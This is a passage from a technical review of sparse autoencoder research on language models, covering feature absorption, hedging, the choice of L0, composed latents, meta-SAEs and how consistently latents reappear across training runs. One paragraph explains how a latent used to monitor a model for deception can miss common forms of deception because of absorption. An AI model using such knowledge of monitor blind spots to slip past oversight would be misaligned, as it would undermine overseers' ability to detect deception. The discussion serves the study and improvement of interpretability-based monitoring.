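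In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a linear probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

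To test whether the model uses this contribution, they ablated each latent active on "short", one at a time. Removing latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of the correct letter against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

Latent 1085 presumably also carries other information about the word, which could have caused the drop. To test this, they projected the probe's direction out of the latent and repeated the ablation, which then had no significant effect. The drop therefore came from the latent's small component along the S direction. This is good evidence that the model represents "starts with S" on "short" in much the same direction as on other S words, and that its answer depends on this representation, but the experiment covers only one word in one dictionary.

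Absorption may also explain some failed attempts to edit the model. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's real first letter to zero and switched on the latent for another letter at its average strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model answer with the new letter. But the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete change on some words to none on others. If another latent has absorbed the real letter on some word, the main latent is already inactive, so setting it to zero removes nothing.

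### How common is absorption?

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter they first find the main latents, allowing for ordinary splits such as upper and lower case, with the same 0.03 threshold on F1 that they use to count splits. They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent although the probe correctly finds the letter. If a letter has more than 200 such tokens, they draw a random sample of 200. On each token they estimate the effect of ablating every active latent, and they count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

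- its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe
- its ablation lowers the score by at least 1.0 more than the ablation of any other latent

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens on which the probe correctly finds the letter.

Chanin and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. The similarity threshold is very permissive, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space already have a typical similarity of about 0.02. They describe it as a quick filter to avoid needless ablations, and most absorbing latents they found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. The condition on the ablation effect is much stricter, and they report that any value between 0.5 and 3.0 would work equally well.

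Absorption turned up in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates varied widely between letters, but on average they were higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35, so in the worst dictionaries specific latents have taken over from the general one on roughly a third of the tokens where the letter can be read. They also describe SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues covering more than 200 dictionaries. In that benchmark, increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except one that forces the first latents to reconstruct activations on their own.

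It makes sense that absorption increases with dictionary width, since a child feature can only absorb its parent if it has its own latent, and wider dictionaries have latents for more of the specific cases. A dictionary with no latent for "short" would have to use its S latent for that word.

Sparsity also changes the kind of mistake a first-letter latent makes. At low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fires on the wrong tokens but misses many of the right ones. At high L0, it fires on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones. No single latent matched the probe at any setting.

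These rates all come from one spelling task. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because "short" always starts with S and the same few thousand common words recur constantly in a language model's training text. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because around layer 18 Gemma 2 2B moves information about the first letter from the word's position to the position where it answers. Ablating a latent at the word then no longer changes the answer. Chanin and colleagues suspect that absorption continues in later layers, but they can't confirm it with this measure.

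They consider their rates underestimates because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. That is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the measure counts a token wrongly. The rates are more useful for comparing dictionaries than for estimating how much absorption there is.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

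A narrower dictionary may absorb less, but if it is too narrow to give each correlated feature its own latent, it mixes those features in one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this error feature hedging.

The same parent and child, at the same frequencies, can also be modelled by a dictionary with only one latent. If the latent's direction is w1 and its value is the projection of the activation onto w1, it reconstructs every S word exactly except "short", where it misses w2, and the expected squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction from w1 to w1 + 0.24w2 raises the error on ordinary S words from 0 to 0.05 but lowers the error on "short" from 1 to 0.55, so the expected error drops to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single latent at these frequencies, the child's share in the latent was also about a quarter of the parent's.

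A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case because the child never appears without its parent, so including some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the two features are merely correlated and each can appear alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If they appear together less often than chance would predict, the latent includes a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty again has no effect. In these experiments, an autoencoder with enough latents for both features learned the merely correlated ones correctly.

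Hedging and absorption change a parent's latent in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Condition | Parent and child features | Any correlation |
| Latent for the child | Has its own | Has none |
| Effect on the parent's encoder row | Subtracts the child's direction | Adds some of the child's direction |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

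To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. They also continued training a copy on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption alters only the encoder row of a parent's latent, as in the family of dictionaries above.

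On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was largest for dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents. It shrank with width but was still present at 65,536 latents. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary with 8,192 came to track links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction tracks "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces such links, so the two have the kind of general-to-specific relation that should produce hedging.

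The individual case is convincing, but the average is harder to interpret because random directions are a lenient control. Differences between two training runs and new latents both probably lie mostly along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Some of the measured change could therefore occur without hedging, especially the small remainder in the widest dictionaries.

The toy results show that changing the width can't by itself make every latent match one feature. A narrow dictionary may have a latent for "starts with S" that also contains a little of "short". A wider dictionary may remove that mixture but have a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short".

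### The wrong L0 also mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, at least roughly, though researchers usually treat it as a free choice between a sparse description and an accurate one. If a typical activation contains 11 features and the autoencoder can use only five latents, six features are lost unless the active latents include parts of them. The autoencoder can best include them by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually occur with that latent's own feature.

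They demonstrated this with five features, of which two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, but none of one another. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative amount of the first feature instead. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

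A larger test used 50 features, with 11 present on average. With L0 set to 5 for both, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the dictionary of true directions had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, the standard comparison in the field, would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

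An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. Autoencoders recovered the features when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training, but they still had many wrong latents at the end when it started too low and was raised to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the decoder directions with one another. Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the artificial data. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents on more than 100 classification tasks also did best near 200. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below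 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is strong, because the theory, the artificial data and the probes all support this, but the value of 200 is less certain. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range, and its lowest point was not at 200. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope also suggest a lower value. The best single latent for a letter was most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. A probe that combines several latents can make up for gaps in each one, which may be why it works best at a higher L0. There may be no value that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that some latents in one dictionary fired too often while others still fired too rarely.

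A low L0 probably causes some absorption too. Absorption appeared in a variant of the TopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty. In that experiment, an average of 2.14 features were present but the autoencoder could use only two latents per activation, so absorbing a parent freed a latent for another feature. With an L0 of 2.14 or more, the correct dictionary would have reconstructed the data almost perfectly, and absorption would have barely improved the reconstruction. By contrast, a penalty on the latents' values encourages absorption however weak the penalty is.

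### Errors relative to a target

Researchers can tell that a merged latent is wrong in artificial data because they know which features they put in, but with a language model they are still trying to find the true features. Shi and colleagues object that a merged latent is an error only relative to a stated target, because the model itself may merge correlated features. If two properties nearly always occur together, a model with limited space may store them along one direction. A dictionary with a single latent for both would then describe the model correctly, even though it doesn't match our list of properties.

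Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples. The inputs on which a latent fires are such a set, so every latent has a concept of its own, whether or not people have a word for it. On this view, latent 6510 exactly represents "S words except 'short' and certain others". It fails only as a detector of the human concept "starts with S", because its set leaves out some S words.

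A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and a linear probe classifies activations with the same kind of boundary. Since the probe detects S words well, including "short", a single latent could do so too. The gap in latent 6510 therefore comes from the training objective rather than from a limit on what an encoder can express.

For absorption, the objection is much weaker in the one case that Chanin and colleagues examined closely. Besides the human label, they had ablations showing that the model uses the S direction when it spells "short", so a dictionary whose S latent doesn't fire on that word misdescribes something the model does. One could reply that at layer 3 much of the activation on "short" still comes from a single vector that the model stores for that word, and that one latent describes this vector fairly. That latent would describe how the activation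 arose, while a separate S latent describes how later layers use it. These descriptions require different dictionaries, and the activations alone aren't enough to choose between them.

The case against hedged latents in language models is weaker. The change in the "rel" latent shows that a longer dictionary divides the information differently, but not that the model treats "rel" and style sheets as separate features. Testing that would take an experiment like the one on "short", in which researchers remove one component of the latent and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

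### Using a latent as a detector

Someone who wants to monitor a model for, say, deceptive behaviour might pick a latent whose strongest activations all come from deceptive text. Because of absorption, the latent's failure to fire is only weak evidence that deception is absent. A particular form of deception may be common enough to have its own latent, and the general latent may then not fire on it, even though the model represents deception as clearly as ever. These misses fall on the cases for which the dictionary has specific latents. Since dictionaries have latents mostly for frequent concepts, the detector may miss some of the most familiar examples.

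Researchers typically interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, so they don't see the cases it misses. Those texts can show that the latent is precise, but finding the missed cases requires labelled examples collected without using the latent.

The missing information can still be recovered from the dictionary as a whole. In the two-feature example, the S latent contributes 1 − δ of the parent's direction on "short" and the "short" latent contributes δ, so their contributions along w1 sum to 1 for every degree of absorption. But calculating this sum requires knowing w1, and anyone with enough labelled examples to find w1 could probe the activations directly. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, in which five supervised methods detected the concepts better than latents did. The comparison doesn't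 show how much of the difference is due to absorption.

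## Are the narrow latents atoms or compounds?

The latent for "short" carries part of the direction for "starts with S", so a latent can be narrower than a feature and still contain more than one feature. Leask and colleagues saw signs of this when they stitched dictionaries together. Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square". In feature composition, one latent combines separate features that occur together. If this is common, widening a dictionary can replace atoms with compounds.

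### Why sparsity favours compounds

Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes, where every input has one of each. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one.

If every feature has strength 1 and the six directions are at right angles, both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. With decoder directions of length 1, the active latents' values add up to 2 in the smaller dictionary and √2 (about 1.41) in the larger one. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss, whether the penalty is on the number of active latents or the sum of their values, even though it captures nothing that the smaller one misses.

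The number of possible compounds grows quickly. With five attributes of ten values each, a dictionary needs 50 latents for the separate values and 100,000 for the full combinations. It can also merge only some of the attributes:

| Grouping of the five attributes | Latents | Active per input | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 50 | 5 | 5.00 |
| One pair, three separate | 130 | 4 | 4.41 |
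| Two pairs, one separate | 210 | 3 | 3.83 |
| One triple, one pair | 1,100 | 2 | 3.15 |
| All merged | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

Merging one pair adds only 80 latents, so compounds can appear in dictionaries far too small to hold every combination. The best grouping depends on the dictionary's width, and several groupings may be equally good, since nothing in this example favours pairing colour with shape over colour with size.

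Composition differs from both hedging and absorption. In the colour example, the merged features are statistically independent, neither is the parent of the other, and the dictionary has enough latents to represent them separately.

### Compounds in a toy model

Till argued in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?* (2024) that a penalty on the sum of the latents' values could make autoencoders learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (2024), using a small model that compresses four features into two dimensions. The features form two pairs, which we can call blue/red and square/circle, and the model stored each pair as opposite directions along its own axis.

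At first, every input had one colour and one shape of equal strength. Five autoencoders trained on the model's activations learned only one latent between them for a single colour or shape. The equal strengths weaken this evidence, because they put every activation on a diagonal between a colour axis and a shape axis, which makes the combinations the natural units of these data. Anders accepted this criticism when a reader raised it.

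The autoencoders learned the diagonals even more consistently when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. Two diagonal latents can together reconstruct any blue square exactly, even though no fixed mixture of blue and square matches them all. If blue has strength a and square has a smaller strength b, the "blue square" latent can take the value (a + b)/√2 and the "blue circle" latent the value (a − b)/√2. Because circle points the opposite way from square, the two latents add up to blue with strength a and square with strength b.

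The two values add up to √2·a, compared with a + b for separate latents. Averaged over all strengths, these sums are 0.94 and 1. Both dictionaries have four latents and use two per input, so the diagonals do better only because the penalty is on the sum of the values. This advantage would disappear in a TopK autoencoder, which limits only the number of active latents.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of the inputs contained a single feature. By the same calculation, the average penalty is then 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for diagonal ones, so it favours the atoms. The autoencoders found the atoms more often, but not reliably. Some compounds may therefore result from training that settles on a poor solution rather than from the objective. This may be less of a problem at realistic sizes, since Anders reported early signs that training settles on poor solutions less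 often with larger dictionaries.

### Compounds that the model builds

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives a different reason to expect compounds, based on the language model rather than the sparsity penalty. A sum of features doesn't record which features belong together. "A blue square and a red circle" contains the same colours and shapes as "a red square and a blue circle", so the sums are identical. A model that distinguishes them must bind each colour to its shape.

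One mechanism they discuss multiplies the two representations. If x is the vector for one item and y the vector for the other, the model could form all products of their entries and compress the result back to the original number of dimensions:

r = π(xyᵀ)

If x and y are each sums of a few directions from a list of m, then r is a sum of directions that each represent a pair, and there are m² possible pairs. A thousand features would give a million directions. The model itself would contain these compounds, so a dictionary with latents for them would describe it correctly.

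A simpler mechanism uses a matrix A to move the second vector to other directions, then adds the result to the first, giving x + Ay. An attention layer does something similar when it copies information from an earlier token. A dictionary trained on such sums would probably find 2m latents, two for each of the m concepts, because each concept has one direction in x and another in Ay.

Wattenberg and Viégas find a possible example of compounds in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Its dictionary has no latent for English prepositions in general, but it has separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry. The sparsity penalty could produce the same pattern, so these latents don't show which explanation is right. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and the evidence that real networks bind features by multiplication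 is mixed.

The two kinds of compound need different tests. If the sparsity penalty merges "blue" and "square", the compound's direction lies between theirs, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. If the model multiplies them and the compression behaves like a random projection, the compound's direction is almost at right angles to both, so comparing directions would not reveal the parts.

### An autoencoder for latents

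Leask and colleagues looked for parts within the latents by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each latent's decoder direction as a sum of a few directions from its own list, the meta-latents.

They applied it to a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 49,152 latents. These directions were the entire training set, so training passed over them 2,000 times. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four are active on each latent, and it explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. Three examples give an idea of what it finds:

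| Latent | Active meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | German; electricity; famous people; science and scientists; astronomy and space; initial capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland; sports activities; sports leagues, activities and actions; initial R |
| Android operating system | Operating systems; mobile phones; Californian cities |

To check whether such decompositions make sense more generally, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI. It first described each latent from texts on which the latent fires, then described each meta-latent by what the latents that use it have in common. It was then given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to pick that latent's description from five, four of which belonged to random latents. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

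The meta-latents also resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2's activations, and many have a close match in the dictionary with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. A few latents from a narrow dictionary can therefore approximate many latents from a wide one. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often compositions rather than atoms.

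### Do these latents really have parts?

The meta-SAE finds some structure. Its meta-latents explain 55% of the variance, while the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a typical direction in 768 dimensions. But the meta-latents still leave nearly half the variance unexplained, whereas the parts of a blue square add up to the whole. Max Planck, another famous German physicist, would presumably share many of Einstein's meta-latents. If the model can tell the two men apart, its activations must contain something that identifies Einstein, and the meta-SAE may leave that out.

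Absorption could also produce these decompositions. When the "short" latent absorbs "starts with S", its direction becomes the sum of the two features' directions. A meta-SAE that separates them again is undoing the absorption, which isn't evidence that the feature "short" has parts. The meta-latent for words starting with a capital E fits this explanation well, since absorption is common for first letters.

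Directions can also be similar because the features are associated. Californian cities are not a constituent of the Android operating system, though texts about technology companies often mention both. Suppose a model has 100 features with directions

dᵢ = (s + uᵢ)/√2

where s is a direction they all share, and the uᵢ are at right angles to s and to one another. All these vectors have length 1. A meta-latent along s captures half the squared length of every dᵢ, even if the model never represents s by itself and each feature is atomic. The clusters of true features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured would look like this. The 55% figure is therefore compatible with compounds and with clusters of related atoms.

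The matching test can't distinguish these possibilities either. "Sports" and "Ireland" would be enough to pick out rugby from four random latents even if they were only associated with it. The test is also somewhat circular, because a meta-latent's description is based on the latents it is supposed to identify. This probably matters little, since each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average. A harder test would be to have the model tell Einstein from Planck.

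Even if the latents are compounds, the meta-latents aren't necessarily their atoms. The meta-SAE has its own width and sparsity limit, so a wider one might split "science and scientists", and a sparser one might merge "German" with "scientist". The meta-latents' resemblance to latents in smaller dictionaries doesn't show that they are atoms, because those dictionaries are incomplete and their latents split too. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units.

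Better evidence would come from removing the "German" component from the Einstein latent and checking whether the model gets his nationality wrong but still gets his profession right. The ablations that Chanin and colleagues ran on the "short" latent came closer to this test. They are stronger evidence of a separate part than a meta-SAE provides, because they show that the model uses the part.

### Training against compounds

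A dictionary of compounds contains many similar directions. In the example with six directions at right angles, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the separate colours and shapes all have a similarity of 0. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty on similar decoder directions to the training loss. The penalty is the squared cosine similarity between each latent and the latent most similar to it, averaged over all latents.

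Comparing every pair of latents would take too long for a large dictionary, so at each step the training procedure randomly divides the latents into groups and compares only those in the same group. The main dictionaries have 65,536 latents in eight groups, so a latent and its nearest neighbour are compared about once every eight steps.

On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 70, this reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with conventional autoencoders. It also produced 9% more distinct latents and improved the removal of misleading correlations from a classifier by 6%. It explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of on each token.

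The 15% reduction is hard to interpret, because Korznikov and colleagues measure composition with a meta-SAE. A meta-SAE depends on directions that latents share, and their penalty pushes the latents' directions apart. The composition rate could fall even if the latents became no more atomic. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour fell far more than the composition rate, to less than half the BatchTopK value and close to that of random directions. The drop in absorption is better evidence of improvement, because absorption tests check latents against a labelled property.

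Anders and colleagues had already tried two penalties on cosine similarity in their toy model. Neither helped, because the diagonal directions, like those of the single features, are either opposite or at right angles to one another. A similarity penalty therefore can't distinguish between the two solutions.

A similarity penalty could also separate features that the language model represents with similar directions. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) propose that features at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles to each other, while features at the same level may overlap. If so, "dog" and "cat" could have similar directions without either being a compound. Their Matching Pursuit autoencoder chooses one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. This favours right angles between successive choices without forcing all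 latents apart.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with others on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. The design reconstructed activations best, but its latents shared more information than those of an ordinary TopK autoencoder and were harder to interpret. Two designs that build dictionaries in levels, from general to specific, had much lower composition rates than TopK. But if Costa and colleagues are right about overlap, a high composition rate may partly reflect the model's geometry.

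The 2025 paper *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* makes near-orthogonality part of the definition of an atom. It measures the overlap between latents with the matrix DᵀSD, rescaled so that each latent has an overlap of 1 with itself. Here D contains the decoder directions and S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹. Because S depends on D, near-orthogonality is easy to achieve on average. If the decoder directions span n dimensions, the squared entries of DᵀSD before rescaling add up to n. When the diagonal entries are similar and there are many more latents than dimensions, the typical overlap after rescaling is about 1/√n, the same as for random directions, whatever the latents represent. A low average overlap would therefore not distinguish atoms from compounds, although unusually large overlaps between particular latents could be informative.

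In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) select latents by their estimated effect on the language model's predictions. In each of seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, they kept the fewest latents that accounted for 90% of the candidates' total estimated effect, then trained a new dictionary with those latents' encoder rows fixed. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 were selected in both of the last two rounds. This method takes the model's own computation into account, but it selects latents for importance, not atomicity. A "blue square" latent could have a large effect because the model uses "blue" and "square" separately.

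*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) reports results for two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Larger dictionaries recovered a growing set of stable latents and kept the high-level ones while adding detail. If compounds simply replaced atoms, the high-level latents would disappear as dictionaries grow, so this is evidence against wholesale replacement, at least in those models. It doesn't show that the stable latents are atoms, because a compound that occurs often enough could also reappear at every dictionary size.

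## Do two training runs find the same features?

A direct test of uniqueness is to train two dictionaries on the same activations, with the same width and other settings but different seeds (random starting points). This test needs a rule for deciding when a latent in one dictionary is the same as a latent in the other.

### When are two latents the same?

Researchers can compare the decoder directions of two latents, the texts on which they fire, or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a measure for each comparison. For latents j and k, with decoder directions d of length 1 and values h, the measures are:

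- decoder similarity: dⱼ · dₖ
- activation similarity: E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])
- causal similarity: E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

E is the average over inputs, and e is the change in the model's output when a researcher ablates the latent. All three measures are cosines, so 1 means perfect agreement.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose one latent fires when French is present at a strength of up to 2, another fires when the strength is above 2, and both add the French direction. Together they reconstruct every French text. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. Conversely, if French and law always appear together at equal strength and their directions are at right angles, separate latents for the two have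 an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0.

Causal similarity also depends on the later layers. If those layers were linear, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after those layers transform them. Two latents with almost the same direction can therefore have opposite effects. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the later layers discard the first coordinate, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

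Most comparisons between training runs use decoder directions, which researchers can read from the trained dictionaries without running any text through them. A match is good evidence that two runs found the same direction, but weaker evidence that the latents play the same role in the model.

### How many latents do two runs share?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

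They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

The matching method doesn't explain this low figure. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave almost the same share, and the similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so the threshold doesn't split a single cluster. But latents that didn't form properly in training could lower the share, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out latents whose encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less.

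Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries. On average, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that doesn't. Nine runs are too few to establish that the share levels off, but they show that a handful of runs won't find every latent that training can produce.

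Many of the unshared latents are easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. One of them fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts well where it fires. Its partner in the other run has a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fires on short fragments inside longer words.

The overlap varied with the training setup. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. On Pythia, the overlap fell as the dictionary became wider or used more latents per token, and rose with longer training. The lower overlap between wider dictionaries counts against the hope that larger dictionaries converge on one complete list. But wider dictionaries also contain more latents for rare concepts, which have fewer training examples, and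 this could explain the lower overlap. The increase with longer training fits this explanation.

Earlier work found much higher agreement. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width and found counterparts for 94% of latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported similar results across two seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the text sample. Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with a penalty on the latents' values. In their own tests, ReLU autoencoders of this kind also agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did.

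According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed. Similarities between these dictionaries are therefore not independent evidence that training finds the same latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

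They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares differ considerably between designs:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
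| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries agree best across runs but reconstruct worst, which suggests a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off isn't strict, because JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK at an L0 of 80, with a third as many unstable latents. Longer training doesn't remove the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents in the TopK dictionaries fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

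Dictionaries trained on the same model can mostly agree or mostly disagree, depending on their design. A figure such as 42% or 30% therefore reflects the training method as well as the model, and can't by itself show how many of the model's features are well defined.

### What do the unstable latents contribute?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To account for this difference, they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones and measured how much the reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage.

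Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents. Stable latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics.

Matching latents one to one can exaggerate disagreement when one run splits a latent that the other keeps whole. If one dictionary has a single base64 latent and another has three, at least two of the three will lack a partner. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, which is like moving piles of sand. Each latent in the first dictionary has a pile proportional to its energy, which is its average squared value. Those piles are rearranged into the piles of the second dictionary. Each unit of sand moved between two latents adds 2 × (1 − activation similarity) to a total, and the method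 finds the rearrangement with the smallest total. A unit adds 0 if the two latents always fire in the same proportion and 2 if they never fire together.

The optimal plan gives a total transport cost for the pair of dictionaries and shows where each latent's energy goes. Suppose a latent splits into two that never fire together, one with 60% of its energy and the other with 40%. The plan divides the energy in those proportions, so it shows the split correctly. The cost is still about 0.56, because neither new latent fires on all of the old one's cases. A high cost can therefore come from orderly splitting or from unrelated latents, and researchers have to look at the plan to tell which. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a term that spreads the energy more widely, so even a dictionary compared with itself can have a positive cost.

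They applied this method to TopK dictionaries from four models. The smallest, TinyStories-1M, was trained on simple children's stories, and its dictionaries had only 64 latents. The average cost between seeds was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of dictionaries disagreed more on the family stories, so the measured agreement depends on the text as well as on the dictionaries. The other three models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and TinyStories-33M, showed no clear difference between topics. With ten seeds each, their confidence intervals for the difference all included zero.

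In one pair of TinyStories-1M dictionaries, both runs had a latent for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent almost 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy made up only 55% of the second latent's total. The second latent therefore covers most of what the first does and more, which a simple match would not show.

Two runs agree best on the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction. In the three larger models, the weakest latents together held about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch between runs. The strongest latents held about half of the energy but accounted for only 16 to 29% of the mismatch. This agrees with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who used a different measure of similarity.

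The weakness of unstable latents is reassuring when a dictionary is used to summarise a model's common behaviour. It is much less reassuring when the dictionary is used to claim that the model never does something, because a rare latent can still matter a great deal on the few texts where it fires.

### Stable subspaces

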